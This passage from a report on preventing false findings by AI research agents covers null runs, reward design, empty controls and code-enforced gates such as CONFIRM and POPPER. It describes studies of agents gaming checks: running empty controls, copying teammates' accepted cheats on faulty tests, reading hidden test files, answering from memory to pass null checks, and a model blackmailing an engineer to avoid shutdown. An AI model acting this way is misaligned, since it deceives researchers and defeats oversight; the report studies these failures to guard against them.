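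Time series can hide leaks in the same way. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) traced agents' most inflated claims to test periods chosen at random. Neighbouring periods had overlapping outcomes, so the models had in effect seen part of the answers. In 26 of the 28 runs with this mistake, the agent claimed a result more than 0.2 above its actual score. Claude Sonnet made the mistake in 18 of 35 runs, Opus in five and Fable in none. When the prompt required a gap between training and test periods, no claim was more than 0.049 too high. A null run that shuffled individual rows would not reveal the leak, because shuffling would destroy the overlap between periods.

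### Recognizable nulls and the cost of rerunning

Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled every column independently, which removes all relationships between variables. In the shuffled data, tall players are no heavier than short ones, and a child's age is unrelated to every other variable. An agent that looks at a table of correlations could notice that something is wrong and answer no for that reason. Its low null scores would then understate how often it reports false findings in realistic data.

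The datasets are also public, so the agent may remember the published answers. Memory alone won't necessarily fool the Overlap check, because an agent that answers from memory will also say yes on shuffled data. But if the agent can also recognize data that look shuffled, it can answer no on those and yes from memory on the real data, passing both checks without having learned anything from the data. Liu found that Claude Opus 5.5 could recall some historical investment returns without any tools, so this is a practical concern for newer models too.

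Gunsilius and colleagues took precautions against both problems. They left the real relationships among the other variables in place, removed names that could identify the studies, renamed the variables and changed the years. They also searched the logs of all 24,542 sessions for the studies' titles and authors and found no mention of them. In early trials, the sample size in the documentation did not match the data, and the agents spent time trying to reconcile the two, so the researchers updated the documentation for each run. Whoever sets up a null run should check for such clues, including in file names and dates.

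At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 200 runs would cost about $340, which is a lot for a quick look at a spreadsheet but little for a result that will influence a clinical trial. Longer investigations cost much more per run. The results also don't carry over to other agents, and Rewolinski and colleagues relied mainly on one model that newer ones have since surpassed. The rates for newer models range from 3% or less, when Liu's prompt included the 5% rule, to nearly 100%, when GPT-6-Luna was asked for a compelling finding.

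A false-positive rate therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt, budget and kind of data it was measured on, and changing any of them calls for new null runs. The model can also change without the user knowing. OpenAI offered Sol and Terra only under undated names, so Liu reran both without the 5% rule instead of relying on the earlier results.

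## Training agents to run the checks

No published experiment seems to have trained a research agent specifically to run negative controls. The closest is *Fisher-R1*, which trained small open models to choose a statistical test and report a correct p-value. The training made the models considerably better at statistics, but it never rewarded them for running a control. We can therefore only infer whether agents can learn to run controls routinely.

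### Learning from p-values with known answers

This kind of training takes thousands of tasks with answers that code can check. Published studies rarely provide such tasks, so the developers simulated their data. A language model wrote a simulation script for each of 27 statistical methods, and the scripts generated 8,642 tasks that varied in subject, sample size and wording. The effects were null, medium or borderline (with a p-value in an ambiguous range).

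In one task, each of 200 web requests goes to one of two groups of servers, and the agent has to say whether response times differ between the groups. A few requests are very slow, so the Wilcoxon rank-sum test suits the data better than a t-test, which compares averages. The t-test gives a p-value of 0.071, and the Wilcoxon test gives 0.018. The task gives the agent the question and the data but doesn't specify a test.

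The answer key gives the p-value from the right test on that dataset, whether or not the simulation contained an effect. About one null task in 20 should therefore have a significant p-value as its correct answer, and the agent earns full marks for reproducing that false positive. This makes sense for teaching statistics, because a sound test errs at that rate when there is no effect. But the agent learns to calculate the evidence correctly without learning to question it.

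The training had two stages:

1. **Fine-tuning.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 4,611 worked analyses, each of which explored the data, checked the assumptions of a suitable test, ran it and drew a conclusion. Code kept the 3,851 that reached the right decision with a p-value reasonably close to the key. The small model learned to imitate them.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempted each task eight times, and code scored the attempts. Training then made the better-scoring attempts more likely and the others less likely.

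The score, or reward, for an attempt is

R = 0.9 × r_p + 0.1 × r_c

Here r_c is 1 if the agent correctly decides whether the result is significant at the 5% level, and 0 otherwise. The larger part, r_p, depends on how close the agent's p-value, p̂, is to the one in the key, p*:

r_p = exp(−|z(p̂) − z(p*)|), where z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

The function z converts a p-value into a distance from the centre of the bell curve, so 0.05 becomes 1.96. Values of z above 5 count as 5. An attempt without code or a readable final answer earns nothing.

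Comparing raw p-values would not work, because it would treat confusing 0.5 with 0.6 and confusing 0.1 with 0.0000000001 as errors of almost the same size. But 0.5 and 0.6 show a similar lack of evidence, while 0.1 is weak evidence and 0.0000000001 is overwhelming evidence. On the z scale, an agent gets an r_p of 0.86 for the first error and 0.03 for the second.

The formula gives the conclusion little weight. If the answer key is 0.04, an agent that reports 0.06 and wrongly finds nothing significant scores 0.76, while one that reports 0.01 and reaches the right conclusion scores 0.63. The low weight discourages guessing, since an agent can get a yes-or-no question right half the time without looking at the data.

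### How much the training helped

The developers tested their models on P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks built from economics and biology papers and from teaching material in medical statistics. They reran every reference analysis to produce the answer key, and experts audited each task. The 222 hard tasks require more specialized methods or contain planted problems such as outliers.

An answer is strictly correct if the conclusion is right and the p-value is within 0.5 of the key on the z scale. With a key of 0.03, for example, any p-value from about 0.008 up to 0.05 would count. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters (7B and 14B) started from versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming:

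| Model | Right conclusion, hard tasks | Strictly correct, easy tasks | Strictly correct, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 7B | 37.5% | 36.3% | 13.2% |
| 7B, fine-tuning only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 14.3% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning only | 52.3% | 44.4% | 25.2% |
| Fisher-R1 7B (both stages) | 63.4% | 65.7% | 30.6% |
| Original 14B | 51.5% | 41.4% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1 14B (both stages) | 65.8% | 64.2% | 33.0% |
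| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 64.7% | 30.5% |

Fine-tuning alone mostly made single runs worse. But on hard tasks, the chance that at least one of three runs would be strictly correct rose from 25% to 30% with fine-tuning, and to 44% with reinforcement learning added. Imitation during fine-tuning seems to have given the model more good approaches, and reinforcement learning then made it use them more reliably.

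GPT-5.4, which newer OpenAI models have since replaced, did about as well as the trained models on the strict measure. Fisher-R1 14B led by 2.5 points on hard tasks, a small margin given that each model's score varied by about 1.6 points between runs. On easy tasks, GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion more often, 93% of the time against 87%. A model that matches GPT-5.4 and is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers would still be useful for private data.

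Much of the 7B model's improvement after training came from completing more analyses. In one run of each version on all 425 tasks, strictly correct answers rose from 124 to 212, while operational failures fell from 185 to 36. Among runs without an operational failure, the share of strictly correct answers rose only from 52% (124 of 240) to 54% (212 of 389). The original model may have finished mainly the easier tasks, in which case the trained model did as well on a harder set.

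The trained model made 213 errors in that run. In 78, it misspecified the statistical model or study design, including 29 where it chose the wrong method. In 65, it mishandled problems such as outliers and missing values. The developers found no case where it set up the right analysis but got the arithmetic wrong.

P-Bench also leaves out the situations where agents produce most of their false findings. Every task supplies one hypothesis and fixes the threshold at 5%, so the agent never has to correct for multiple tests or decide which of many results to report. The false findings that Gunsilius and colleagues counted came from that kind of choice, not from faulty statistics. An agent could score perfectly on P-Bench and still find something "compelling" in nearly every null dataset. The developers acknowledge the lack of multiple-testing correction and warn that such agents could give weak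 claims false legitimacy.

### Why training needs null data

Suppose a trainer gives an agent 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a false finding and 0 for missing a real effect. If every training task contains an effect, an agent that always reports one scores 1 point per task. An agent that reports an effect only when a permutation test with 80% power detects it averages 0.8, because it misses a fifth of the effects. Reinforcement learning would therefore teach the agent to skip the test.

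If half the tasks contain no effect, always reporting one scores 0 on average, and never reporting one scores 0.5. A permutation test with a 5% false-positive rate scores 0.8 on the tasks with an effect and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on the null tasks, for an average of 0.85. With these figures, testing scores highest of the three policies when between about 10% and 89% of the tasks are null.

Null data can teach an agent to guard against chance, but guarding against bias takes another kind of task. Suppose half of the null tasks also hide a bias, such as a batch effect or a background with the wrong GC content, that makes the ordinary test significant every time. The agent can add a negative control that exposes the bias nine times in ten, but also wrongly rejects one sound result in 20. The average scores are then:

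| Strategy | Every task has an effect | Half are null | Half are null, and half of those are biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report an effect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Never report an effect | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Permutation test | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Permutation test and negative control | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The negative control raises the average score by 0.43 when there is hidden bias and lowers it by 0.02 when there is none, because it sometimes rejects a true finding. Without a control, an agent facing biased data would score higher by reporting nothing than by trusting its test.

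Fisher-R1's training data include null tasks, but the reference test is valid by design, so a negative control would have nothing to detect. Running one would also use some of the 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) allowed for each response. If anything, this training probably discourages controls slightly. To reward them, a trainer would have to plant biases that only a control reveals.

*CONFIRM* (2026) presents a benchmark of 489 claims about brain scans. Of these, 150 have a deliberate flaw, such as randomly shuffled diagnoses, and the right answer for those is to withhold the claim. The benchmark only tests agents, but a trainer could build training tasks the same way.

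### Empty controls

A trainer could also reward the agent for running a control, whatever the agent concludes. The trainer wouldn't need to know the right answer, so this would work on real data as well as simulations. The scoring guide for *TruthInsightBench* already has an item of this kind. Of the 15 points it gives for control testing, three are for a control with no signal, such as random labels or an untreated sample.

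The danger is that the agent learns to run empty controls, which look right in a report but could hardly have changed its conclusion. In the example above, a working control lowers the score by 0.02 on unbiased data because it occasionally rejects a true finding. An empty one never rejects anything, so it earns the same bonus without that loss. Agents could empty a control in several ways:

- **Using the wrong null model.** For example, an agent with several scans per person shuffles the scans individually, which makes a chance difference look significant.
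- **Running too few shuffles.** An analysis that reports a false finding in 20% of null datasets will still come through three shuffled datasets without one about half the time.
- **Ignoring the result.** The agent runs a good control, the control fails, and the report explains the failure away. This needn't be deliberate. The agent that Rewolinski and colleagues tested sometimes took high p-values as support for a claim, and it could misread a control in the same way.

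*Phantom Evidence* (2026), an analysis of how AI produces false positives in science, sets conditions that would exclude most of these. The control must match the real data in everything that could produce the result, except the effect in question. It must go through the whole analysis, including any selection of results, and the researcher must fix the criteria for success beforehand.

The same work proposes measuring how much evidence a control provides. Suppose a system picks the right item out of 100 in 90% of trials. If its success rate in the control is 1%, the level of chance, a correct pick is 90 times as likely when the claimed ability is real as when it isn't. If the control succeeds 20% of the time because some information leaked in, that ratio falls to 4.5. A trainer could reward a high ratio, but the agent could then earn more reward by building a control that destroys far more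 than the effect, so that nothing could succeed on it. The trainer's code, not the agent, should therefore build the control data used for scoring.

Another fix is for the trainer to test the agent's control on two hidden datasets, one with a bias but no effect and one with an effect but no bias. The agent gets the bonus only if the control fails on the first and passes on the second, so a control that always passes or always fails earns nothing. To keep the agent from ignoring the control's result, the trainer can also withhold the bonus whenever the agent's conclusion contradicts it.

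*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to rewarding good scientific practice directly. Its agent, Faraday, gets a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour to recreate the figure by running experiments. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scores the attempt from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria, including whether the agent tested what the paper describes and whether it acted with scientific integrity, and the reward is the average of the five scores. The judge can rerun the agent's code instead of relying only on the write-up. The agent never sees the scoring guide, which makes it harder to aim for the criteria alone.

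Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of tasks from machine-learning papers, according to the judge's scores. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work where the judge rated it higher. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday was less likely to hard-code results or take shortcuts that would make its work look better.

These results are encouraging for rewarding process, but replication has the same weakness as a training set in which every task has an effect. The tasks come from well-known papers, and most of their figures presumably show something that works, so an agent that always assumes the published effect is real will usually be right. Integrity is also only a fifth of the score, so an attempt with 0 for integrity and full marks for everything else would still score 0.8.

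### Blanket caution

Rewarding only the right answer avoids empty controls, but it can teach an agent to report almost nothing. This is most likely when real effects are hard to detect. In the example with half null tasks and no hidden bias, if the permutation test has 20% power instead of 80%, an agent that uses it earns an average of 0.55, barely more than the 0.50 for never reporting an effect. If the penalty for a false finding also rises from 1 point to 3, the two strategies earn the same, and an agent can skip the test and always answer no without losing reward.

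Liu's experiment with investment returns illustrates this, although it used a written rule rather than training. The rule eliminated GPT-6.1 Sol's false findings but also most of its detections of real effects. Scored as above, with half the tasks null, Sol's score would fall from 0.60 without the rule to 0.53 with it, close to the score for never reporting anything. Claude Opus 5.5's score would rise from 0.53 to 0.70 because it kept most of its detections.

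The natural fix is to add positive controls to the training tasks. These are planted effects of several sizes, most of them large enough for a competent analysis to find. The trainer should track missed effects alongside false findings. Fisher-R1's reward already gives some protection, since an agent that always reported a p-value of 0.5 would earn about 0.69 on an average null task but only 0.07 on a task whose answer key is 0.001.

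A trainer can also ask for the probability that the effect is real and score the answer as 1 minus the squared error. An agent that answers 70% earns 0.91 if the effect is real and 0.51 if it isn't. Its expected score is highest when the stated probability matches the true chance. This scoring suits borderline data, where requiring a yes or no rewards guessing.

### Would the habit carry over to new fields?

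An agent trained to shuffle labels in medical trials might not think to check GC content in a motif analysis. Fisher-R1 is somewhat encouraging because it learned from simulations and improved on real data from several fields. The developers also checked that no P-Bench question closely resembled a training question. But the simulations covered many of the same statistical methods as the benchmark, so the results are better evidence of transfer to new subjects than to new kinds of analysis. The training set had only 60 examples of tasks with planted data problems, and on such tasks the 7B model's strict accuracy nearly doubled but reached just 23%.

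Faraday trained only on machine-learning papers. When Falck and colleagues tested it on papers that apply AI to other sciences, it beat the two larger models on 60% of tasks, compared with 73% on machine-learning papers. Some of its advantage carried over, though both kinds of paper involve running machine-learning experiments.

Research on AI safety shows in more detail how trained habits generalize. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also gave reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

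A different kind of training data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, was even more efficient. It matched the direct approach's best result with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written principles, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

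If statistical habits work the same way, 10,000 examples of permutation tests would be a poor way to teach controls. Better training data might show a researcher asking whether to leave out a control that came out badly, with an answer that explains what the control rules out and what to report. Nobody seems to have tested this, and choosing a null model is quite different from refusing to blackmail someone, because an agent that can explain why controls matter may still pick a bad one.

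Explanations also can't make up for a bad reward. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking (earning points by exploiting flaws in the scoring) if the training tasks encourage it. Empty controls are a form of reward hacking, so a trainer who rewards them should expect to get them, however well the model can explain why they are worthless.

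Other evidence on teaching principles is mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their intended principles before fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values depending on what they had read. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early results in which reading about well-behaved or badly behaved AI made no substantial difference in realistic tests. Some effects appeared in tests that resembled the documents, but they tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning. The models and documents differed, so it isn't clear which result would hold for research habits.

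*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is more pessimistic about current methods. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It therefore seems safest to assume that a trained habit holds only for the kinds of analysis where it has been tested. Anyone who trains an agent to run controls should keep whole fields out of the training data and measure how often the agent runs useful controls in those fields.

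### Would the habit survive in a team?

Agents increasingly work in groups and read each other's results, which may undo good habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. It could instead submit honest code that failed, or report the fault.

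Of the agents working alone, all running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Much of the cheating stemmed from one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone with that sentence and no example to copy, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had neither the sentence nor an example.

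A research team could easily recreate these conditions by telling its agents that findings with a p-value below 0.05 go into the final report, which is much like Vaid's sentence about accepted code. If one agent then gets a finding accepted without a control, others may skip the control too. This is a guess, since Vaid tested only programming problems with a faulty test, but it would be easy to test with null datasets.

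Rejecting bad work later did not stop agents from copying it. When the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing one. One explanation is that a rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to cheat. In data analysis, a rejected report might similarly show which subgroup gives a small p-value.

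Warnings from honest teammates worked better, at least before a cheat had been accepted. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem 70% of the time, even with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had seen none. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In networks of 256 agents where no cheat was labelled "accepted", none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. It therefore seems sensible to start a fresh agent for each analysis and to keep findings that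 lack a control out of the shared record.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That could reflect its training, although Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model may behave well in one kind of team and badly in another.

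### Training or written instructions?

Instructions require far fewer resources than training, and an agent can load them when needed as a "skill", a reusable file of guidance and scripts. The most direct comparison comes from Fisher-R1, which gave the original models the three most relevant pages of documentation for the statistical language R. On hard tasks, this raised strict accuracy from 13.2% to 18.5% for the 7B model and from 23.7% to 29.1% for the 14B model. For the 14B model, that was more than half the gain from training. On easy tasks, however, the 14B model reached 64.2% with training and 46.6% with documentation, and the documentation made the 7B model slightly worse.

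These pages describe functions but do not tell an agent to run a control, so a good skill might do more than they suggest. Liu's rule was a single sentence, yet it nearly eliminated false findings. In small preliminary trials for *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take planted shortcuts, strict instructions to follow a scientific process also reduced cheating. Those trials also used software that limited what the agent could do, so the instructions may not account for all of the reduction.

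Vaid's agents all had a written rule against cheating, but most broke it once the record made cheating seem acceptable. Agents could likewise ignore a skill that requires a shuffled-data run if their team keeps accepting findings without one.

A fair comparison would test four versions of the same model, one with a plain prompt, one with a written skill, one trained with planted biases, and one with both the skill and the training. Each version would analyze null datasets, datasets with planted effects, and datasets with a hidden bias, all from fields left out of the training. About 140 null datasets per version would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% false-positive rate from a 15% one. The experimenters should also count how often a failed control changes the agent's conclusion, because an agent could learn to run controls every time without acting on the results.

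## Enforcing the checks with rules outside the model

An agent trained or instructed to run controls can run a good one and still ignore the result. The alternative is to let the agent propose hypotheses and run analyses, but have separate code decide which findings it may report, using criteria fixed before anyone has seen a result.

Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, tested how enforcing a rule differs from asking a model to follow it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the disk location of the held-out test data and wrote programs to improve a predictive model. One prompt rewarded accuracy alone and told the model to load any test data it could find. All 49 working programs for a private dataset read the test file. When the operating system hid the file from the same programs, every attempt to read it failed, which shows that the barrier works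 against programs that try to read the test data. Under an ordinary prompt, no program tried to read the file, so the experiment doesn't show that agents cheat unasked.

### Fixing the plan before the results

Gates need a frozen analysis plan to check the results against. Software freezes a plan by computing a hash, a short string derived from the file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so anyone who has the original hash can detect an edit.

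A hash doesn't show when the plan was written, so a researcher who keeps the hash on their own computer could rewrite the plan after seeing the results and compute a new one. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) recorded its hashes only locally, and therefore describes its plans as locked in advance, not as preregistered. For *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an outside service timestamped the hash before the experiment, and the software would not start without a record of it. The experiment command in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) also will not run if the plan differs by even one byte from the committed version.

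Even an outside timestamp can't prove that the agent hadn't analyzed the data before committing to a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that preregistration protects against p-hacking only because the data don't exist when the researcher commits to a plan. An agent with an existing dataset could try 40 analyses, freeze the best one and then run it as if for the first time. The simplest protection is to keep the outcome data away from the agent until the plan is frozen. If the agent has already seen them, the gate should require a complete log of what it tried.

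### CONFIRM's five gates

*CONFIRM*, which appeared in November 2026, applies this approach to brain imaging:

1. The agent turns a question into a plan. For "Is the hippocampus smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease?", the plan names the outcome, the two groups, the expected direction, the background variables, the number of tests and the pass criteria. It also names one dataset for discovery and another for replication.
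2. Code checks the plan's format, then hashes and locks it before reading any outcome data.
3. Fixed scripts fit the models and save the results.
4. Five gates check the plan and the results.
5. The agent writes a summary, and code discards any number that doesn't match the saved results.

| Gate | A claim about a single brain measure passes if |
|---|---|
| Search history and multiplicity | The effect is significant after a correction for every test tried |
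| Measured confounds | The analysis adjusts for any site, scanner, field-strength or software variable linked to the supposed cause |
| Power | The design has at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect, by default 0.3 standard deviations |
| Analytic stability | At least 60% of a fixed set of alternative analyses agree |
| Independent replication | Every replication dataset also shows a significant effect (p < 0.05) in the expected direction |

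The multiplicity gate counts tests in three ways and uses the largest count:

M_eff = max{M_declared, M_logged, M_fitted}

Suppose the plan lists one test, the agent's log records 40, and the scripts fitted 12. M_eff is the largest of these counts, 40, so the significance threshold is 0.05/40, or 0.00125. A p-value of 0.01 would pass if only the planned test counted, but it fails at this threshold. Using the largest count avoids counting the same test twice, but it is too low if any of the 12 fitted tests are missing from the log. A claim also fails if the search history is unknown.

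The power gate requires about 175 people per group for a simple comparison of two groups at the 5% level. The stability gate runs 24 analyses by default, which vary in whether they include head size, whether they include the scanning site, which of three ways they treat outliers and which of two types of model they use. At least 15 must agree, but only 12 include the site, so a real effect that is visible only after adjusting for site can't pass. As with the m-value, a result from the one correct analysis can look fragile.

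A researcher chooses one of three reporting standards before seeing the results. Screen requires the multiplicity and confound gates, Replicate adds the replication gate, and Full requires all five gates. Only Full allows the agent to call a claim "confirmed".

### Testing the gates on flawed claims

Of the 489 claims in CONFIRM's benchmark, NeuroClaimBench, 150 are negative controls with a deliberate flaw:

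- In 42, the groups come mostly from different scanning sites.
- In 42, the claim is the best of many tests, without a correction.
- In 42, the diagnoses are randomly shuffled.
- In 21, the sample is too small.
- In three, the effect does not replicate.

The main comparison used 46 claims that have an agreed answer, all about single brain measures. The published literature supports 31 of them and does not support the remaining 15. Most of the other claims have no agreed answer. Every method received the same evidence, including how strongly each site or scanner variable was linked to the supposed cause.

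| Method | Flawed controls accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule for grading evidence | 38% | 40% | 65% |
| Single model judge | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| p < 0.05 in every dataset | 28% | 13% | 52% |
| Panel of three model critics | 23% | 13% | 48% |
| CONFIRM-Screen | 3% | 40% | 61% |
| CONFIRM-Replicate | 1% | 13% | 48% |
| CONFIRM-Full | 0% | 13% | 48% |

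The other methods failed mainly on the site-confounded controls, accepting 79% to 100% of them, while a simple rule rejected every one. The model judges were capable models, and they accepted these controls even though the evidence they were given showed that site was linked to diagnosis. This is probably the best argument for putting such checks in code.

However, the results overstate CONFIRM's advantage, because the controls were built around the same failures that its gates test. On the 46 claims from the literature, CONFIRM-Full did no better than the panel of model critics or the plain significance filter. Judging by the percentages, the panel accepted only about one of the 108 controls that had no site confound, so a panel that reliably checked for site differences might close most of the gap. Removing the confound gate raised CONFIRM-Full's acceptance of flawed controls by 24 percentage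 points, but removing the multiplicity or stability gate alone changed nothing, because other gates rejected the same claims. Nobody has shown how CONFIRM handles flaws that its designers didn't anticipate.

The benchmark includes shuffled data, but CONFIRM has no gate that reruns each claim's analysis on shuffled labels before deciding whether to report it. If one of its scripts produced too many false findings, as the cluster formulas for brain scans did, the multiplicity gate would accept the misleading p-values. The replication gate might not help much either, since it fits the same model to the new data.

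CONFIRM-Full, the strictest standard, withheld 59% of a larger set of 51 literature-supported claims, which includes patterns across the whole brain. Of the withheld claims, 87% had failed to replicate in the independent cohort, so many of these rejections may be reasonable. The published effects may be false, or the cohort may have been too small or too different to show them.

Of 65 claims that CONFIRM-Full had confirmed in its own analyses, only 16 (25%) passed all five gates when retested on held-out data, compared with 5 of 144 (3%) that it had withheld. The low pass rate for confirmed claims is partly due to sample size, since another 22 of them failed only the power gate.

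### Revising a claim that failed

When a claim fails, CONFIRM shows the agent the failed gate and the parts of the plan that must stay the same. The agent may then propose up to five revised plans in each of three rounds. Code rejects any revision that changes the question, the expected direction, the datasets or the thresholds, or that drops a background variable.

In one example, the claim that healthy older people have larger ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain) failed because the scans had been processed with four versions of a program, and the version was linked to age. The agent proposed three revisions that added the version as a background variable. Code rejected one because it also restricted the analysis to people aged 65 or older, a subgroup not on the permitted list. The other two passed all the gates and were supported by held-out data.

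Each revision counts as another test, so after one original test and 15 revisions the threshold falls to 0.05/16, or about 0.003. In a trial on 215 withheld claims, CONFIRM's feedback led to 70 revisions that passed every gate. Asking the agent to criticize its own work led to 54, and telling it only that the claim had failed led to 49. But of the CONFIRM revisions tested on held-out data, only 17% were supported, compared with 9% and 7% for the other two methods. A revision that passes on the original data should therefore remain exploratory. Repeated revision alone did not get flawed claims through, since none of the 10,716 revisions of the 150 controls passed.

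A gate can be easier to manipulate if its threshold depends on the search. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, studied agents searching for trading strategies. To pass, a strategy had to beat the best score expected from luck, calculated from the number and spread of the scores so far. Adding mediocre candidates reduced the spread, which could lower the threshold. Gençay's remedies are to set a minimum spread beforehand and never let the threshold fall. CONFIRM avoids this problem because extra tests can only make its threshold stricter.

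In Gençay's experiment, agents reported no certifiable discovery in 36 of the 37 searches with the gate, but reported a strategy in all 16 searches without it. The selected strategies did not reliably make money on held-out data in any version of the experiment. The gate stopped the agents from reporting poor strategies but did not help them find better ones.

### POPPER and e-values

CONFIRM tests one fixed claim. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, which instead takes a broad hypothesis and lets agents design a series of tests that could falsify it. A design agent is given only the names and descriptions of the available data, and proposes something that should be true if the hypothesis is true. A model checks whether the proposed test is relevant. Another agent then analyzes the data and returns a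 p-value, which code converts into an e-value.

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from a fair bet of 1 against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of getting back 10 or more is at most 1 in 10, because otherwise the average payout would exceed 1.

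Multiplying e-values is like staking all the winnings on the next bet. If every bet is fair given what came before, the whole series is fair no matter when you stop. POPPER therefore counts a hypothesis as validated when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated false-positive rate. The threshold is 10 for a 10% rate and 20 for a 5% rate. Ordinary p-values don't allow you to choose freely when to stop. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), checking the results 100 times as data arrived led to false positives in 37.6% of studies.

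POPPER converts each p-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1

Its published example fits κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. The hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal:

| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
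| 2 | Does its activity follow that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that affect its activity also affect the pathway? | No result | – | – |
| 4 | Are rare variants in it linked to immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The final product is above 10, so the hypothesis passes at the 10% level. That final value is about half the product of the three e-values, which would make sense if the failed third test was given a p-value of 1.

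This flexibility reduces statistical power. Reaching 10 in a single test requires a p-value of 0.0025 or lower, while an ordinary test at the 10% level requires only 0.1 or lower.

### What POPPER assumes about each test

POPPER's guarantee requires that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test is also true. The second test of ZAP70 probably doesn't meet this requirement, because two genes that are both active in immune cells tend to have correlated activity across tissues, whether or not one regulates the other. Fa and Culjak cite a similar false positive from POPPER's own error analysis, in which an agent took a genetic association in one type of white blood cell as evidence of regulation.

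Each p-value must also be valid given everything the agents have already seen, so they can't choose a test by looking at the data it will use. It helps that the design agent sees no data, but the agent that runs the test inspects the data before picking a statistical method, so the data could influence its choice (the "forking paths" problem). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also have seen a public dataset in training, and that ignoring failed tests can bias the result if failure is related to what the test would have shown.

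Finally, the decision to stop must depend only on the evidence so far. Code can enforce this rule easily, but the other assumptions depend on the agents' judgement.

To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of each dataset. They set the tolerated rate at 10% and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The three figures in each cell are for DiscoveryBench, a collection of published findings from six fields, and for two sets of hypotheses about genes that regulate interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma:

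| Method | False positives | True hypotheses validated |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% / 8% / 9% | 64% / 58% / 59% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13% / 34% / 30% | 61% / 90% / 72% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31% / 26% / 17% | 74% / 80% / 65% |
| General coding agent (ReAct) | 8% / 0% / 0% | 38% / 1% / 2% |

POPPER kept false positives close to the 10% limit and found far more true hypotheses than the general coding agent. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, false positives rose to 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the interleukin-2 set. The rule for combining evidence was the same, but it can't make up for bad p-values. As in the flu-vaccine example, shuffling also removes misleading correlations, so these rates are little help in estimating how often POPPER would mistake two genes' shared activity for regulation.

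The guarantee also applies to one hypothesis at a time. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains that e-values allow repeated looks at accumulating data but don't correct for searching in many places. If an agent submits 100 false hypotheses to POPPER at the 10% level, about ten could pass. In *Evidence-Gated Research*, Guo (2026) simulated a search that applied a valid e-value test to 500 worthless candidates in a row without correcting for their number. The search accepted at least one in 99.9% of runs.

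### Keeping the statistical test away from the agent

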